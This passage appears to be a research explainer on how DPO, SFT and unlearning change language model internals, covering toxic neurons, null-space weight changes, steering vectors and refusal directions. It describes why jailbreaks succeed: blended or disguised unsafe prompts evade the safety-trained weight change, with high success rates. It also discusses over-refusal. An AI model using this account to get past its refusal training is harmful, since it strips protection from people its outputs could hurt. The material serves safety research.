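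The result shows that a small edit can make the model toxic again, but it is weaker evidence about how DPO had made the model less toxic. Multiplying a neuron's key by ten makes the neuron far more active wherever the key still matches the residual stream, so that an activation of 0.35, for example, becomes 5. It doesn't create a match where there was none. Seven neurons that active might produce toxic text even if DPO had worked mainly through other neurons.

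### Four groups of neurons

Later work suggests that DPO reduced toxicity mainly through neurons other than the most toxic ones. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. In each original model, they then set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If dampening those neurons explained DPO's effect, this should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did.

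| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original model, 256 toxic neurons adjusted | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's reduction reproduced | 24% | 3% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Original model, four neuron groups adjusted | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

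The toxic neurons reproduced about a quarter of the effect in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5% in the other models. (The GPT-2 scores differ from those of Lee and colleagues because the two teams used different automatic scorers.)

The rest came from tiny changes across the whole network. After DPO, 52% to 58% of all neurons contributed less along the toxicity direction than before and the others contributed more, for a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by the direction of their value vectors and whether their activations were positive before DPO.

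| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change under DPO | Share in Llama | Share in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward toxicity | Positive | Falls | 25.4% | 6.9% |
| Toward toxicity | Negative | Falls further below zero | 24.4% | 39.1% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 24.6% | 3.2% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises toward zero | 25.5% | 50.9% |

Only the neurons in the first row match the original explanation. In Gemma and Mistral, each group made up 20% to 30% of the total.

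Adjusting all four groups of neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. The adjustment could reduce toxicity more than DPO because it left out the neurons that DPO had moved toward toxicity. The adjusted models matched Wikipedia text less well than the DPO models did, so the adjustment did not reproduce everything that DPO does.

Yang and colleagues then tried to imitate DPO without training. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduces toxicity. This matched or beat DPO on the toxicity score in all four models, but the match with Wikipedia text was again worse, a side effect on prompts where toxicity was never a problem.

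Neither experiment tests whether DPO's effect depends on context, because every prompt in the toxicity test was chosen to draw out toxic text. The first experiment used the same average activations for all prompts and still reproduced most of DPO's effect. A uniform shift can therefore produce most of the effect when the behavior is unwanted everywhere, but DPO might still make a more selective change when the behavior is wanted in some contexts.

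### Weakening a behavior and removing it

Other experiments also suggest that preference training leaves opposing mechanisms in place. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how each component of a model affects a preference by setting the component's output to zero and recording how much this helps or hurts the preferred response. It compares components that support the preference with others that work against it on the same input. DPO changed these effects substantially and could weaken the opposing ones, but some opposing effects persisted. The tasks include summarizing posts and answering from supplied documents, so the finding is not confined to toxicity.

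Zhang and colleagues also found components that support the preferred response on some inputs and oppose it on others. Switching off a component because it is harmful on average could therefore worsen the model's responses to inputs where that component helps.

Removing a capability outright is a separate research goal called unlearning. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) trained toxicity probes at many layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the toxicity direction changes from layer to layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.5 for most pairs of layers. They therefore trained models to make their internal states on toxic text perpendicular to the toxicity direction at nine layers, from early to late. This cut toxicity by 6% to 24% across four models, compared with 2% to 3% for a method designed to remove dangerous knowledge.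 A lower toxicity score alone can't show that the capability is gone, because DPO also lowers the score.

### When only some prompts should be refused

The toxicity experiments had no prompts on which toxic text was the right answer. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied a task with both safe and unsafe prompts, using a small model trained on an artificial language. Each prompt combines an operation with some material to apply it to, much as "design a bomb" combines "design" with "bomb". Whether a prompt is unsafe depends on the combination, since "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are both harmless. The data contain context contrast because the model had to carry out the operation on safe prompts and output a special null token, representing refusal, on unsafe ones.

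One study compared SFT, DPO and an unlearning loss. The unlearning loss trained the model to imitate the preferred responses and made the less preferred ones less likely, without using a reference model.

All three left the existing weights mostly intact. If W is the weight matrix of one part of a layer before safety training and ΔW is the change, that part computes Wx + ΔWx on input x after training. Two properties of ΔW explain how the model came to refuse selectively. The added term ΔWx lies mostly in directions that W can't produce (the left null space of W), and it is large for unsafe prompts but close to zero for safe ones.

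In a made-up example, a layer has two inputs and two outputs. The first input describes the task and the second measures harm. The original layer copies the first input and ignores the second. The change that safety training makes to the layer copies only the second input.

| Prompt | Input (task, harm) | Output of the original layer | Added by safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
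| Unsafe | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Unsafe but disguised | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.1) |

Later layers can use the second output as a signal to refuse. Nothing has changed on the safe prompt, so the behavior depends on context. The disguised prompt barely activates the signal, so the model responds to it much as it would to a safe one.

Jain and colleagues measured whether a model's internal state on a given prompt was closer to its average for safe prompts or for unsafe ones. Successful jailbreaks produced states closer to the safe average, and the weight change from safety training (ΔW) had little effect on them. Attacks that put a safe and an unsafe operation in the same prompt succeeded 31.5% of the time against one DPO model. Attacks that blended safe and unsafe material succeeded 97.2% of the time, and their internal states were closer to those of safe prompts. The detailed comparison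 included only successful attacks, so it can't show how well closeness to safe prompts predicts whether an attack works.

### How SFT differed from DPO and unlearning

DPO and unlearning separated safe from unsafe prompts more widely than SFT did. They also made the model's response to an unsafe prompt less sensitive to small changes in the input, and the resulting models were harder to jailbreak. Jain and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity to the training targets, which are nearly the same for every unsafe prompt.

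The methods may differ mostly in how far they change the model's weights. DPO separated the prompts more with a larger learning rate than with a smaller one. When Jain and colleagues extended the SFT model's weight change, using W + αΔW with α above 1, the model resisted jailbreaks better without losing performance on safe prompts. SFT had evidently changed the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough. Similarly, in the toy model, SFT and DPO differ mainly in step size.

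The researchers found similar clusters in real models when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 500 safe and unsafe instructions. The chat models had gone through several kinds of further training, so the comparison supports the general account but not the ranking of the three objectives.

### Why a fixed steering vector ignores the prompt

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain why the effect of a fixed steering vector doesn't depend on what the prompt contains. Suppose the log-odds of a behavior rise in a straight line as the internal state moves along some direction. Adding m times that direction then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever they were before. Examples in the prompt act as evidence, which adds separately:

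log-odds = b + a · m + γ · N^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples in the prompt that show the behavior, b is the starting tendency, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. In the toy model's notation, steering changes b but not w.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B by asking whether it would say various statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath, after up to 128 examples. Predictions for steering strengths not used in fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's behavior. The formula breaks down when the vector is very large, and steering had no clear effect in some other models. They fitted the formula to averages over many questions, so individual questions may vary more.

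The same increase in the log-odds of refusal can still change the refusal rate by very different amounts. The table shows this for three hypothetical prompts where steering adds 4 to the log-odds.

| Prompt | Log-odds before | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0 | 50% | 98.2% |
| Harmless look-alike | −3 | 4.7% | 73.1% |
| Ordinary question | −8 | 0.03% | 1.8% |

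This model still distinguishes harmful requests from ordinary ones because it did so before steering. Most of the leakage falls on the look-alikes. A tester seeing these rates might conclude that training had taught the model a proxy cue, even though the intervention did not depend on the prompt.

### Is DPO itself a steering vector?

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO amounts to little more than a steering vector, and that it teaches models how to behave without changing what they believe. Their argument starts from the same geometry as the "No" and "Never" example, in which DPO moved the internal state along the difference between two tokens' vectors. If h is the residual stream after the last layer, and e₊ and e₋ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens, then

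log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) = h(x) · (e₊ − e₋)

The direction e₊ − e₋ does not depend on the prompt.

The direction in which h is pushed depends on the pair of tokens, however. Preferring "Sorry" to "Sure" pushes h in a different direction from preferring "Paris" to "London". Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that the identity alone gives no common direction when the tokens vary, and that claiming one requires a further approximation. For full responses, the identity holds exactly only at the first token where the two differ. If most pairs in a dataset contrast a refusal with compliance, their directions may well be similar, but that similarity would come from the data.

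Raina and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two collections of rated conversations and measured how training shifted its final internal state on new prompts. The cosine similarity between the shift on an individual prompt and the average shift was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model nearly restored its original behavior.

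Cosine similarity compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. Raina and colleagues describe the change as α(x) · v, where v is fixed but its multiplier α(x) can vary from prompt to prompt. If α(x) were near zero on safe prompts and large on unsafe ones, the change would follow a single direction, but its size would still depend on context. Jain and colleagues found something close to this in an artificial setting, where safety training gave the internal states of unsafe prompts one dominant direction and barely changed the spread of those for safe prompts.

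The subtraction worked, which suggests that the lengths were fairly similar on the prompts Raina and colleagues tested. But a preference for better conversation applies to nearly every prompt, so little in their data would have made DPO affect some prompts and not others.

### A test against behavior

If DPO only added a fixed vector, it should shift the log-odds of a behavior by about the same amount in every context. Published refusal and acceptance rates allow a rough check of this. Tan, Chin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO in the DuET-PD experiment, either to resist misleading arguments or to resist those and accept valid ones. Converting their acceptance rates to log-odds gives the following changes.

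| Questions and training | Change for valid corrections | Change for false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge, resist-only DPO | −6.1 | −6.0 |
| Professional knowledge, two-sided DPO | −2.2 | −2.4 |
| Safety, resist-only DPO | −5.3 | −7.7 |
| Safety, two-sided DPO | −0.1 | −4.6 |

On the knowledge questions, DPO changed the model's response to true and false messages by almost equal amounts, as a fixed vector would. On the safety questions, two-sided DPO made the model far more resistant to false claims but barely changed its acceptance of corrections, a combination that no single shift in log-odds can produce.

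So the same loss shifted behavior uniformly in one case and selectively in the other, probably because only the safety questions contained a cue the model could use. These figures are averages over questions. The safety figures also come from few examples, and their resist-only rates are so close to zero that the log-odds are imprecise. But these problems would not easily explain a gap as large as the one between −0.1 and −4.6.

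### Steering that varies with the prompt

Jafari and colleagues tried to make steering depend on context. Their method, MetaSteer, adds small trainable matrices to the attention part of each layer. The matrices stay fixed after training, but what they add to the residual stream depends on the tokens in the prompt. They trained one set of matrices per model, using the DPO loss on preference pairs that cover many concepts, with the desired concept stated in the prompt.

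The method outscored the best reference method on a concept-steering benchmark in all six models tested, which had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The score rose from 0.97 to 1.62 in Llama-3.2-3B but only from 1.53 to 1.59 in Qwen3-4B. Scores on a test of personality traits were almost the same.

For each of 150 concepts, Jafari and colleagues then compared the average change their method caused with an ordinary steering vector. The two matched best for concepts that alter the whole response, such as its language or format. They matched less well for concepts such as how to frame an argument, where the right change differs from sentence to sentence.

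This suggests that a fixed vector suits some behaviors much better than others. The comparison averaged over prompts, so it doesn't show how much the change varied between prompts for a single concept. The researchers acknowledge that low agreement could also mean that a different fixed vector would have worked.

As a side effect, steering made some models more likely to comply with harmful requests when the requests were split into a harmless instruction and a risky concept.

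### Recognizing harm and refusing

Researchers often find a refusal direction by averaging a model's internal states over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Steering the model along this direction can make it refuse more or less. But a safety-trained model usually refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so researchers can't tell from this method whether the direction represents harm or refusal.

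| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Ordinary refusal | Successful jailbreak |
| Harmless request | Over-refusal | Ordinary answer |

The usual comparison is between harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless requests that it answers, so harm and refusal change together. Comparing successful jailbreaks with ordinary answers would vary the harm while the model complies in both cases, and comparing harmless requests that the model refuses with harmful ones that it refuses would do the same for refusals.

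In the jailbreaks that Jain and colleagues studied, the model's internal states resembled those for safe prompts, which suggests that the model no longer represented the harm. But the researchers measured only each state's distance from two averages, so a separate sign of harm could have remained in a direction that this measure misses.

There is better evidence that models can recognize harmful content without refusing anything. Lee and colleagues' probe detected toxic text in GPT-2 before any DPO, and similar probes by Yang and colleagues were over 91% accurate in all four of their models. None of these models had yet learned to avoid toxic text. Spotting a toxic comment is easier, though, than judging whether a request would help someone do harm.

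Refusal itself seems to depend more on later training. Atil and colleagues report that *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) shows that refusal directions change substantially after SFT, while the direction that separates true statements from false ones and the places where the model stores facts stay largely the same. If the representation of harm is also stable, a model that over-refuses may already represent harm correctly and need only a stronger link between that representation and refusal. The tool-calling models had a similar gap between recognition and behavior, since they could distinguish cases that needed a tool from cases that didn't but called the tool in both.

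### What is known about SFT and RL

The evidence does not establish that any of these internal changes are unique to DPO. In the artificial setting, SFT produced the same kind of selective change as DPO, but a weaker one. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) also uses both kinds of loss to train steering vectors for refusal in two small models, one based on imitating responses that show the behavior and the other on contrasting those responses with others.

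Lee and colleagues found that DPO spread tiny changes across the whole model, whereas earlier fine-tuning experiments without a KL penalty had produced concentrated changes in late layers. They think DPO's comparison with a reference model may be the reason, because it discourages large departures from that model. They did not test this by removing that comparison or by running SFT on the same data. Yang and colleagues expect SFT and RL to produce similar groups of neurons but leave both for future work.

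The evidence on RL is the most limited. Its effect can't be isolated in the chat models that Jain and colleagues examined, and the experiments on toxic neurons and null spaces did not include a separate RL run. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL has a smaller effect on unrelated abilities, but they measured this from outputs, so none of these studies shows which neurons or directions change.

All these findings also come from fairly small models. The toxicity experiments use models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues use models with up to 14 billion. The null-space account rests mainly on a tiny model trained on an artificial language. Larger models may represent harm more clearly, which would make selective changes easier to learn, but these experiments did not vary size in a way that could test this.
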